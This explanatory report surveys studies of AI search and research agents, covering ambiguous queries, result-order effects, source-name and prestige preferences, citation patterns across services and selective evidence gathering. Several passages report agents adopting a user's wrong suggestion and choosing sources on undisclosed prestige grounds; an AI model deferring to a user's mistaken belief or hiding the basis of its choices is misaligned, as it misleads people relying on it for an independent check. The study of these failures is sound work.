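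The agents seldom asked what the user meant. When the researchers removed all three kinds of detail, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch asked for clarification in at most 2% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 13% to 18%. In 48% to 93% of cases, the agent showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reports that agents also failed to ask about ambiguous questions in DiscoBench, a test by researchers at Tencent and Tsinghua University. In that test, continuing to search often produced worse results than guessing.

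The study by Wen and colleagues compared different questions, so it doesn't measure how much the answer to one vague question varies between runs. When the researchers replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent" in one question, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. A second run of each version might have shown that much of the difference was chance. The study's averages are more reliable than single examples like this one because they cover hundreds of questions.

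Removing information is also different from rewording a question while keeping its meaning, which was the second part of Tay and Dong's test. Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation or the order of examples substantially changed language models' performance. Tay asked Elicit to find papers that a particular article could have cited but didn't. When his request included the words "search the web", which had nothing to do with the subject, Elicit found the article's full text, extracted its references and went on with the task. Without those words, it used its academic search tool, which could find the article but not its references.

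Wen and colleagues advise users to state the scope and use precise terms. For melatonin, a reviewer could specify adults with insomnia, randomized trials, and the time it takes to fall asleep. People new to a subject may not know which details matter, so clarifying questions from a tool can help. Undermind usually presents such questions before it searches. If a reviewer saves the questions and their own replies, the next person can start from the same request.

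## Experiments on result order, user hypotheses and source names

Repeated runs show how much an agent's sources vary, but not why it picks some sources over others. To find out, researchers have kept the question and the documents the same and changed only the order of the search results, the answer the user expects, or the name of the publisher.

### Result order

Agents cite the top results most often, possibly only because search engines put the best pages first. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), a GPT-5.4 agent answering 130 questions cited 85.1% of the documents it first saw at rank 1 and 42.8% of those it first saw at rank 5. When the researchers reordered the same documents, the effect of position was much smaller, and further tests did not reliably confirm it. About one in seven of the agent's decisions about whether to cite a document also changed between identical runs.

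Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested what happens when the top results contradict each other. They wrote a program to generate small collections of fictional documents, so that models could not know the answers from training. One question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents correctly name Ines Ashdown, two name Maren Morrow, and 15 are irrelevant.

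The first page of results always contained the same three documents: one for the right name, one for the wrong name and one irrelevant. The researchers changed only which name came first. They gave ten models 200 such questions in both orders and allowed three tool calls per question, enough to search once and open two documents.

In nine of the ten models, putting the wrong document first made the wrong answer more common, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty answers that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The table shows the other nine models. Its last two columns cover only the trials in which the wrong document came first.

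| Model | Rise in wrong answers, in points | Trials in which it opened a document with the right answer | Wrong answers after opening one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 91% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 97% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 80% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 99% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 29% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 88% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 95% | 16% |
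| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 83% | 34% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 96% | 4% |

The models failed in two ways. Opus 5 usually didn't open a document with the right answer. In the 58 trials where it opened one, it never gave the wrong name, but it gave the wrong name in 43% of the other trials. MiniMax M2.5 nearly always opened a document with the right answer and still answered wrongly in two-thirds of those trials. An agent like Opus 5 might improve if it read more, while one like MiniMax needs to weigh what it has read differently.

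Some of these wrong answers are more reasonable than they look, because an agent that searched once and opened both documents had one source for each name and little reason to prefer either. Declining to choose would have been sensible, and GLM-5 did so in 89% of trials, which helps to explain its small order effect. The scoring also marked some answers wrong because they mentioned the wrong name without choosing it. When the researchers removed the cases they found, the effect for Opus 5 fell from 26 to 23 points.

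Xiao and Yu also gave the models all five relevant documents in full, so they didn't need to search. Nine of the ten models then showed no detectable order effect, and the tenth, Qwen3-Next, showed an effect of 7.5 points. This suggests that order matters more when an agent has to search. But the models could now see that three documents supported one name and two the other, so the change may come from having more evidence. Even with all the documents, GLM-5 declined to choose about two-thirds of the time.

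Order can matter even when a model has all the text. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four models on pairs of summaries. When the models had to pick one summary, swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the model. Random guessing would reverse half of them, so the higher figures may reflect random choice as much as a preference for one position.

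In *Tampered ML* (2026), models could often tell a machine learning paper from a version with a planted flaw when the two were shown in one order but not in the other. When the more capable models were right in only one order, they usually described the flaw correctly, so they could recognize it but did not do so reliably. A reviewer who asks an agent which of two melatonin trials is better should therefore ask again with the trials in the opposite order.

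The fictional documents in the experiment by Xiao and Yu had a median length of 17 or 18 words, and the snippets often revealed the name. A research agent that reads dozens of papers has many more chances to correct an early mistake. The effect also varied with the rules on tool calls and result pages, ranging from 7 to 36 points for Opus 5 across three versions of those rules. The experiment is therefore good evidence that order alone can change an answer, but not of how often it would do so in a literature review.

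Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, came closer to a real review. They took 200 questions from MS2, a collection of medical systematic reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies. They scored each study from −1, if the outcome it measured clearly fell, to +1, if it clearly rose. Two open models searched the same studies with either the negative or the positive ones listed first. The mean score of the studies the models read differed by 0.24 on average between the two orders, equivalent to about one in eight of those studies changing from clearly negative to clearly positive.

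They also tested Open Deep Research, a public research agent, on 36 debatable claims. The average score of the first two documents it read differed by 0.58 between the two orders. Each pair of runs began with the same query, but 64% of the pairs were using different queries by the fourth search, so the order of the first results had affected what the agent looked for next. These are extreme cases, because search engines don't sort studies by their conclusions. The scores are also for the documents the agents read rather than the reports they wrote.

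### Why order mattered less in a list of songs

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found little position bias in most models, which chose about equally often from every part of a list. They showed 13 models the titles of 48 newly written songs and asked them to pick four whose lyrics they would read. Each model did this 1,440 times, each time with the titles in a new random order and a description of a different fictional listener. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, two small models, modestly favored titles near the top.

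People favored the top of the list much more strongly in the 2006 Music Lab experiment, on which the researchers based theirs. The researchers suggest that limited mental capacity discourages people from exploring all 48 titles. The comparison is rough because people in the Music Lab listened to songs instead of reading lyrics and could sample as many as they liked.

The choice of models can't explain why Xiao and Yu found much larger effects, since Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-Next took part in both studies. The tasks differed in several ways that might:

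- **Conflict.** The song titles did not contradict each other, and a model could pick four. In the fictional collections, two documents gave incompatible answers and the model had to choose one, so a small preference for the first could decide the outcome.
- **The cost of reading.** Every model read the lyrics of exactly four songs. A search agent with three tool calls pays for each document it opens, and may stop after the first.
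- **The meaning of the order.** The song list was random. Search engines normally put the most relevant result first, so a model may treat first place as a sign of quality.

Another part of the song experiment gives the last explanation some support. When the researchers showed how many earlier agents had recommended each song, the models tended to choose the songs with more recommendations. For 12 of the 13 models, choices moved further from those the model made independently when the list also put the most recommended songs first and the prompt mentioned this order. The researchers can't fully separate the effect of position from that of popularity here. Nobody has tested the three explanations against each other, for example by telling a search agent that its results are in random order.

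### When the user suggests a wrong answer

People often ask a question with an answer in mind, such as "I think melatonin helps with insomnia, but can you check?" Xiao and Yu tested this with another 200 fictional questions, each about who wrote a certain work. Each question had two candidate authors, with three documents supporting each. Records from the time named the true author and later records named someone else, so a careful reader could tell which was right. In some trials the user also said they believed the wrong candidate was the author but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. Agents could make up to eight tool calls.

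The wrong suggestion lowered accuracy in six of the nine models with usable results, by 15 to 44 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The six affected models went wrong at different stages:

- **Searching.** GPT-5.6 Luna found a document supporting the right answer in 76% of trials without the suggestion and 21% with it. The suggested name appeared in 14% of its queries without the suggestion and 79% with it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same problem.
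- **Opening.** Qwen3-Next usually still found such a document but opened one in only 26% of trials, compared with 58% without the suggestion.
- **Answering.** Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 opened one about as often as before, or nearly so, but still gave the wrong name in 18%, 25% and 45% of those trials.

The test used a keyword search, which favors documents that contain the words in the query. A model that copied the suggested name into its query would therefore have found more documents about the wrong person, whether or not it treated the suggestion as correct. A search engine that matches by meaning might return a more balanced list.

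Correct suggestions raised accuracy by 2 to 31 points. Following the user therefore helps if the user is usually right, but it defeats the purpose of asking for an independent check.

For six of the models, the researchers then added an instruction either to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis before answering or to read at least one source for each candidate answer. The table shows the change in percentage points from runs with the same wrong suggestion but no added instruction. "Opening" means opening at least one document that supported the right answer.

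| Model | Seek counter-evidence: opening | Seek counter-evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opening | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |

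Asking for counter-evidence worked better than asking the agent to read both sides, probably because an agent can only read both sides if its search has found them. It recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy for GPT-5.6 Sol and about two-thirds for GPT-5.6 Luna. GLM-5 became much more accurate without opening more of the documents that contained counter-evidence, so the instruction seems to have changed how it used them. MiniMax read more of the right evidence but became less accurate.

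Xiao and Yu describe these as exploratory tests, and the results are too mixed to support a general rule. A reviewer who tells an agent to look for opposing studies should check that the final report takes them into account, though leaving the expected answer out of the question is simpler.

Unproductive earlier work can mislead an agent in a similar way. In a third experiment, Xiao and Yu inserted ten steps of searching down a dead end into the agent's history. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in every trial without any history, in 87% of trials after ten irrelevant steps, and in 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models switched 4 to 17 percentage points less often after the dead end than after irrelevant steps, and MiniMax was unaffected. Describing the earlier work as the agent's own or as someone else's made no detectable difference. An agent that takes over another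 agent's notes may therefore repeat its mistakes.

### Changing only the source's name

Models may also have a source preference. To measure it, researchers keep the text the same and change the name attached to it.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, did this with news stories, research papers and products on 12 models, most of them small. Some preferences depended on the subject. When recommending papers for a seminar, the models chose one labeled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health and 19% of the time for computer vision.

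The researchers also used real articles about 3,855 news events, with one article per event from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models preferred the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlet names, models often chose right-leaning articles that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling models not to favor any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

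The form of a source's name can also affect a model's preference. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% of the time under its X handle. An agent might also judge the same melatonin trial differently depending on whether it appears on the journal's site or in a preprint archive, although the researchers did not test this.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) looked for such preferences in live web searches. The researchers gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers, more than half of them for papers. To keep quality roughly equal, they compared only items that appeared in the same list of results and met the same requirements of the request. They also rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position.

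Every model preferred some websites and avoided others in all three areas. The models largely agreed on which ones, so checking one model's selections with another may not reveal these preferences. Among the most common websites that a model favored or avoided, the median favored site was 15 points more likely to be selected than an average website, and the median avoided site was 18 points less likely.

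The model's preference for certain websites could outweigh how well an item met the requirements. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of the two. The model chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred website and the better item came from an avoided one. It did so 2% of the time when the websites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both were neutral.

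Items that met the same requirements could still differ in other ways, so the researchers also swapped the website names within pairs. Depending on the model, the same research paper was 9 to 21 percentage points more likely to win with a preferred website name than with an avoided one. For products, the gap was 19 to 65 points. Most of the effect came from the page's address, and hiding the address weakened the preference.

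Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tested whether a paper's prestige affects which papers models recommend. They wrote 250 research questions in computer science and paired each with ten papers. They gave eight models the papers' titles, abstracts, authors, affiliations, venues and citation counts, and asked them to pick the paper that best addressed the question. They then swapped all the details except the titles and abstracts between high-prestige and low-prestige papers.

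The models changed their pick in 39.2% of cases after the swap, ranging from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. This figure probably overstates the effect of prestige, because the researchers ran each combination only once and couldn't measure how often picks change by chance. Only 41% of the changes were towards a paper with more prestigious details. The share of recommendations that went to the originally prestigious papers is a better measure. It fell from 52.1% with their own details to 32.5% after the swap, and random variation alone is unlikely to cause such a large shift in one direction.

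In a smaller test on three models, the venue had the strongest influence and the authors' institutions had almost none. When a related test gave a middling paper inflated details, the models chose it only 27.1% of the time, compared with the 25.6% expected by chance. Prestige may therefore protect papers that already have it more than it promotes others.

Telling the models to ignore prestige helped only partly. A strong instruction to judge the abstract alone reduced the share of changed picks from 44.2% to 31.4%. It also reduced the share of explanations that mentioned prestige from 31.6% to 7.6%, so looking only at the explanations would make the instruction seem more effective than it was. A milder instruction increased the share of changed picks by an average of 3.9 points in the three most capable models, perhaps partly because it listed fame, institutions and citations but apparently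 not venues.

### When trust in a publisher is reasonable

A publisher's name can be good evidence of quality, since a medical journal with strict peer review will probably publish fewer badly run trials than one that accepts nearly everything. An agent that has seen only a snippet can't check a paper's methods, so it makes sense to open the paper from the stricter journal first. It is also sensible to prefer a medical journal for health research but not for computer vision. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether such preferences are desirable, because they may help users find good sources or stop them from discovering others.

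A journal's name should count for less once the agent has read the paper. Suppose 80% of the trials in one journal are sound and 60% in another, and an agent can judge a trial correctly 90% of the time by reading its methods. Before reading, a trial from the first journal is 20 points more likely to be sound. If the agent judges both trials sound, the chances that they are sound become 97% and 93%, a difference of four points. An agent that still strongly prefers the first journal is giving the journal's name too much weight.

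Song and colleagues showed how a model can learn to favor a source by name. They trained three small models to pick the better of two products, each labeled with an invented shop name. In one version, a certain shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the examples. After training, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time, even when both products were equally good. When the name appeared on the better product in only half the training examples, the models had no preference. The name was useful evidence during training, but the models kept relying on it when it no longer indicated which product was better.

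When users wanted a low price and the search results didn't give one, models also sometimes assumed that a familiar shop would be cheap. Adding the same price to both products lowered how often models chose the preferred shop by 3 to 28 points. This suggests that agents would rely less on a journal's name if they received the abstract or full text instead of a snippet, although the experiment covered only shopping.

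Whether a preference counts as a bias also depends on what the user asked for. Jinadu and colleagues call the effect of prestige a bias because the models were asked for the most relevant paper and chose on other grounds without disclosing them. If a user had asked for highly cited work, the same choice would have been correct. A preference that comes from the user, such as a liking for one newspaper that the agent remembers, raises a similar question about disclosure. Some preferences Khan and colleagues found are hard to defend under any request. For example, models judged a news outlet differently depending on whether they saw its age or its founding year.

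In a systematic review, reviewers normally include every study that meets the stated criteria, regardless of the publisher's reputation, and then assess each study's methods. If trials that favor melatonin appear more often in prestigious journals, an agent that prefers those journals will overstate the benefit, even if every trial it cites is excellent. Reviewers can reduce this risk by removing journal names, authors and web addresses before an agent screens the studies, then restoring them for the citations.

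## Comparisons of the sources that AI search services use

Experiments that swap publishers' names show that a model can favor a source, but not which sources people get in everyday use of ChatGPT or Claude. To find that out, researchers have collected users' conversations and sent the same queries to several services.

### Donated conversations

European data protection law lets people obtain a copy of the data a company holds about them. Amani and colleagues recruited chatbot users through the crowd-work site Prolific to request their conversation histories and donate them. These histories usually include the queries and search results as well as the final answer, so they show much more of the search than a list of citations does. ChatGPT users contributed 143,730 of the 171,264 conversations, which leaves about 9,000 for each of the other three services.

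The table shows averages for prompts that led to a search. The last two columns give the share of search results that the answer cited, first in users' conversations and then when the researchers sent prompts through the companies' APIs.

| Service | Users | Queries per prompt | Results per prompt | Results cited, users' conversations | Results cited, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 310 | 3.1 | 43 | 13.3% | 10.6% |
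| Claude | 102 | 1.8 | 17 | 19.9% | 39.7% |
| Grok | 100 | 4.6 | 41 | 1.8% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek | 101 | 2.6 | 14 | 34.1% | Not available |

ChatGPT and Grok collected about three times as many results per prompt as DeepSeek. Claude sent one query at a time, so it could use each set of results to write the next query, while the other three often sent several at once. On all four services, later queries included more specific dates, places and people.

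A few websites supplied a disproportionate share of the results. The ten most common sites supplied 21.3% of ChatGPT's results and 32.3% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube were the most common sites on both services and also ranked high on DeepSeek, but they were missing from Claude's results. The Chinese social network Xiaohongshu was prominent on DeepSeek and absent from the others. Someone who asks about melatonin may therefore get other patients' experiences from ChatGPT but not from Claude. The data don't show why Claude's results lacked Reddit and YouTube. Claude's search engine may exclude these sites, or the sites may block it.

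Some of these differences may come from the users. People who choose DeepSeek may ask about different subjects, and a service's queries draw on the earlier conversation. Even users who ask the same question may get different sources. Hagar found that a remembered party affiliation changed the political balance of an agent's citations.

The API test avoids much of this problem because every model received the same 1,000 prompts. The top ten sites supplied 47.8% of the results for OpenAI's model and 29% for Grok, whereas Grok's sources were the more concentrated of the two in users' conversations. But OpenAI's model searched for far fewer of the prompts than Grok did, so these figures still cover different questions. On the roughly 130 prompts for which all four models searched, OpenAI's model received the most results, at 36 per prompt, compared with about 25 for Claude, 24 for Grok and 18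 for DeepSeek.

The share of search results that a service cites also changes with its model. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT cited 17.5% of its search results with GPT-4o and 6.0% with GPT-5.2 Thinking, so an average for "ChatGPT" combines several systems.

### AI search and conventional search

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google AI Mode, and to ordinary Google and Bing search. Most of the queries came from trending topics and related questions suggested by Google. The AI services cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the conventional engines returned 10.3 on the first page of results.

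Of all the websites that appeared, 38% were in both the AI and the conventional results, 37% were only in the AI results, and the remaining quarter were only in the conventional results. The 37% is easy to misread because the researchers collected only the first page of results from Google and Bing, and many of those sites may have been on the second page. The figure also counts a website that appeared once the same as one that appeared thousands of times, and it compares the combined results of six AI services with those of two search engines. Copilot alone supplied nearly half of the AI citations.

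AI and ordinary search results also differ in their sources for medical questions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compares Google's AI Overviews with the top five ordinary results for the same questions. The overviews did not cite 55.6% of those results. Commercial health publishers appeared more often in the overviews than in the ordinary results, while academic health systems and government health services appeared less often. This difference matters for a literature review, although a commercial health site can accurately summarize a good trial.

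Studies like these need a baseline for how much a service's results vary when the same query is repeated. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared three Google services on 7,439 queries from December 2025: ordinary search, AI Overviews and the chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They repeated 100 queries on each service to provide that baseline.

| Comparison | Jaccard overlap between pages |
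|---|---|
| Ordinary Google search, same query twice | 0.78 |
| AI Overviews, same query twice | 0.66 |
| Gemini, same query twice | 0.46 |
| AI Overviews and ordinary Google search | 0.18 |
| Gemini and ordinary Google search | 0.16 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 |

Chance variation can't explain the low overlap between services. Differences in list length can't either, because each service returned nine or ten sources on average. The two AI services overlapped the least, even though both use Gemini models.

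Changing the device affected the sources in AI Overviews more than changing the city did. Switching from Newark to Austin reduced the overlap in sources from 0.66 to 0.64, while switching from a phone to a desktop computer reduced it to 0.55. Small edits to the query, such as "what's" for "what is", also changed the sources, and affected AI Overviews more than ordinary search. A reviewer who uses AI Overviews should therefore record the device and the exact text of the query.

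Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, ran 11,000 real Google queries and found an overlap of 0.68 between AI Overviews and ordinary Google search, compared with 0.18 in Grossman and colleagues' study. The figures differ because Huang and colleagues compared the 100 websites that each service used most across all queries, while Grossman and colleagues compared individual pages for each query. If one service cites Wikipedia's article on melatonin and the other its article on insomnia, they share a website but no page. The page-level figure is more relevant to a review.

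### Why low overlap doesn't prove bias

Grossman and colleagues also measured the rank-biased overlap between ordinary Google results and Bing's. It was 0.14, lower than Google's overlap with either of its AI services (0.23 for AI Overviews and 0.21 for Gemini). Low overlap with Google therefore does not by itself show that a service is biased.

Nobody has a list of the correct sources, and two unbiased engines can cite very different pages. Suppose 100 pages answer a question equally well and each engine picks ten at random. They will share one page on average, an overlap of about 0.05. To find a bias, a researcher has to compare each engine's list with a reference, such as the evidence pool, and not only with the other list.

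Some differences have an identifiable cause. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including *Nature*, ScienceDirect, Wiley, Reuters and the BBC, that appeared regularly in Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews. All 21 block Google-Extended, a setting that lets a website keep its content out of Gemini's training and citations. A melatonin review from this version of Gemini would not have directly cited trials on those publishers' sites, though it might have found the abstracts elsewhere. This is closer to a bias in the evidence, because a trial's absence depends on its publisher's policy rather than its quality.

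AI Overviews were also less likely than ordinary search to cite websites that block Google-Extended, although Google says this setting doesn't affect AI Overviews. The researchers could not explain the difference.

Language and platform can change the sources even more. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, took 500 English search queries, translated them into Chinese, and collected the AI overviews that Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu displayed. They compared the full set of websites each service cited across all queries:

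| Comparison | Jaccard overlap between websites | Median similarity of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Google in Chinese and Google in English | 0.034 | 0.79 |
| Baidu in Chinese and Google in Chinese | 0.032 | 0.81 |
| Baidu in Chinese and Google in English | 0.008 | 0.70 |

These overlaps are close to zero partly because Baidu cited only 443 websites, while Google cited 2,843 in Chinese. Even if Google had cited all of Baidu's sites, the overlap would have been just 0.16. Google's Chinese overviews cited 103 of Baidu's 443 sites, or 23%. Li and colleagues warn that the measure is sensitive to the many websites that appear only once or twice.

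Baidu's sources were much more concentrated than Google's. On the Gini index, which is 0 when every website gets the same number of citations and close to 1 when a few sites get nearly all of them, Baidu scored 0.895 and Google scored 0.50 in Chinese. One website supplied 27.1% of Baidu's citations, and many of its most common sources were Baidu's own services, such as its encyclopedia.

The last column of the table measures how close two answers are in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The fairly high scores suggest that different sources often lead to similar answers, but this kind of measure responds strongly to a text's subject. Two summaries that reach opposite conclusions about melatonin might still score highly because they would share most of their vocabulary.

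The researchers searched from Milan while logged in to Google, so a user in China might see different results on Baidu. They also translated the queries by machine, and a Chinese speaker might have phrased them differently.

### Political leaning

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,087 citations from 12 OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models. The citations came from a website where people compared two AI answers to their own questions in the spring of 2025. About 9% were to news outlets. Yang rated each outlet by the political affiliation of the Twitter users who shared its articles. Researchers had obtained these affiliations from voter registration records.

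| Company | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets | Share of news citations to the top 20 outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 67.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 31.9% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 28.5% |

Most of the other citations went to outlets in the center. Reuters and the Associated Press alone received 35% of OpenAI's news citations. The differences between companies remained after Yang accounted for the question's subject, the question's type, and the user's country.

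Left-leaning outlets clearly outnumbered right-leaning ones, but this doesn't establish that the models favor outlets for their left-leaning politics. Yang also found that 90% to 96% of the news citations went to outlets with high quality ratings. If more of the highly rated outlets have left-leaning audiences, selecting for quality would produce the same pattern. Yang says the study can't identify which part of a system produces the pattern.

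Zhang and colleagues used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and found that the average source leaned left on all six AI services and also on the conventional search engines Google and Bing. Some of the tilt may therefore come from the search results or from the news available online.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes an Icelandic public service whose web searches favored outlets with right-leaning audiences. These outlets received 57% of the citations to outlets with a known audience, though that figure is based on only 153 citations to nine outlets. In 287 answers, the service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source.

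Counting mentions of parties can give the opposite result from rating outlets. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) searched Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They used neutral queries, such as "european parliament parties", and counted the parties, politicians and issues in the headlines and URLs of the results.

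In the five European countries, all four engines mentioned the radical right more than any other political group. The researchers found no obvious definition of a neutral share, so they compared Google's results with three references. The radical right's share of mentions on Google was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 points above its result in the previous election, and 17 points above its share of media coverage. For ChatGPT, which answered without searching the web, the excess disappeared when the reference was media coverage.

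In the United States, 83% of the issues in Google's results matter more to Republican voters. The share fell to 62% when the economy was excluded. The other engines were more balanced.

These results are compatible with Yang's. If a left-leaning newspaper publishes a critical article about a radical-right party, Yang's method records a left-leaning source, while the method used by Damião and colleagues records a mention of the radical right. Neither method measures whether the article is favorable.

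How a study treats short citation lists can also affect its results. In Hagar's main analysis, an answer with one right-leaning source scored the same as an answer with three. When Hagar gave less weight to answers with fewer than three citations, the small leftward effect of a Democratic memory became statistically significant.

Medical reviews rarely have left and right sides, but they also need a reference, which is usually the evidence pool.

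### Pages written by AI

An AI search service may cite pages that another AI wrote. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) sent 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 73% of these pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text.

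Pangram classified about 16% of these pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The AI-generated pages came from many different sites, two-thirds of which had only one such page, so blocking a short list of known sites would miss most of these pages.

The accuracy of these figures depends on the detector. In a test on 200 human-written texts, Pangram made no mistakes. But it labeled as human 31% of 105 articles from websites known for publishing AI-written text. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, their true share would be about 23%. Allaham and Diakopoulos therefore treat 16% as a lower bound.

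The study did not test the results of a conventional search engine, so it can't show whether AI search finds more pages flagged as AI-generated than a person using Google would. AI-generated text isn't necessarily wrong. Some of the flagged pages were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, and their authors may have used AI to edit an account of a real trial.

The greater risk for a review is double counting. If ten AI-written pages repeat the conclusion of one melatonin trial, an agent may count them as ten separate pieces of evidence. The reviewer can avoid this by tracing each claim to its original study and counting studies instead of pages.

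### Pages found and pages cited

Most of these comparisons cover only the sources that a service shows the user, which can make two services look more different than they are. If two agents find the same 40 pages on melatonin and each cites five of them at random, their reference lists will share fewer than one page on average, even though they had the same evidence.

Amani and colleagues had the search results, so they could also check claims against results that weren't cited. Only an uncited result supported 14% to 53% of claims, though the model may have learned those facts in training instead. A language model rated the accuracy of ChatGPT's claims on a five-point scale. Claims supported by an uncited result scored 3.33, nearly as high as the 3.47 for claims supported by their own citation, while claims with no support in any result scored 2.84. The uncited pages were therefore reasonably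 good evidence, but readers had no way to check them.

A service can also cite a page and make little use of it. Huang and colleagues measured how much of each AI Overview's content the cited pages supported, and found that Reddit and other forums supported 22 percentage points less than the average source in the same answer. Some of this gap may come from the method, which favors long pages because they have more passages that could match a claim.

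The difference between results and citations may also explain conflicting findings about Reddit. Reddit dominated the results that ChatGPT received in the donated conversations, but social media made up only 0.1% of the citations when Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with web search. The model may find Reddit pages but seldom cite them. The two studies also used different models, and one used the API while the other used the app, so these differences could explain the conflict instead.

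Even a company's own records may be incomplete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) compares the pages that models visited, according to their logs, with the pages they cited. Gemini gave no citations in 92% of its answers. GPT-4o's visited and cited pages matched almost perfectly, probably because OpenAI had filtered the logs. Grok's very low citation rate in the donated conversations could be a similar artifact, since it cited 25.5% of its results through the API.

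A reviewer comparing two services should therefore look at their full lists of search results first, then their reference lists. Chat app users can ask the company for a copy of their data, as participants in the donation study did, although the level of detail depends on the service.

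## When selective searching changes a review's conclusion

A report can cite every source accurately and still be one-sided if the agent chose pages that don't represent the rest of the search results. A full list of those results shows what the agent could have read, but not whether its selection was representative.

Suppose an agent reviewing melatonin first opens a trial that found a benefit from prolonged-release tablets. Its next query includes "prolonged-release", which returns more trials of those tablets, most of them also favorable. After five favorable trials, the agent decides it has enough evidence and stops searching. It summarizes all five correctly, so a reader who checked every citation would find no mistakes, but might never learn that several trials of ordinary tablets found no benefit.

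Each result an agent finds influences its next query, which pages it reads and when it stops, so the pages it reads are not a random sample of those available. Xiao and colleagues call this process adaptive evidence sampling and found that the order of studies changes which ones agents read.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, examined where failed searches went wrong. About 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find, began with exploring in the wrong direction, compared with about 6% on GAIA. The researchers also ran each question five times, and on BrowseComp the average overlap between the runs' queries fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 by the third. Agents that investigated specific candidates but seldom switched between them succeeded 25% of the time.

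To avoid committing to an answer too early, HypoSearch starts up to five searches from different hypotheses and compares the evidence before choosing. With the model Qwen3.5-122B, accuracy on a small version of BrowseComp rose from 46.7% to 60.0%. Most of that gain seems to come from searching more than once, because taking the most confident of five ordinary runs gave 58.3%. On ResearchRubrics, which grades long reports, the gains over a single run were only 0.9 to 4.9 points. A literature review has no single correct answer, so committing early would leave out evidence, which is harder to notice than a wrong answer.

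### Three references for neutrality

Whether a report is one-sided depends on what it should have looked like. There are at least three possible references:

- **The evidence pool.** A neutral report has the same mix of favorable and unfavorable studies as all the relevant documents.
- **The weight of good-quality evidence.** A neutral report gives most weight to what the best studies found. Wikipedia's policy on neutrality is close to this. According to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), the policy covers both the tone of an article and the balance of viewpoints in reliable sources.
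- **Equal space for each side.** A neutral report presents both positions at similar length, however much evidence each has.

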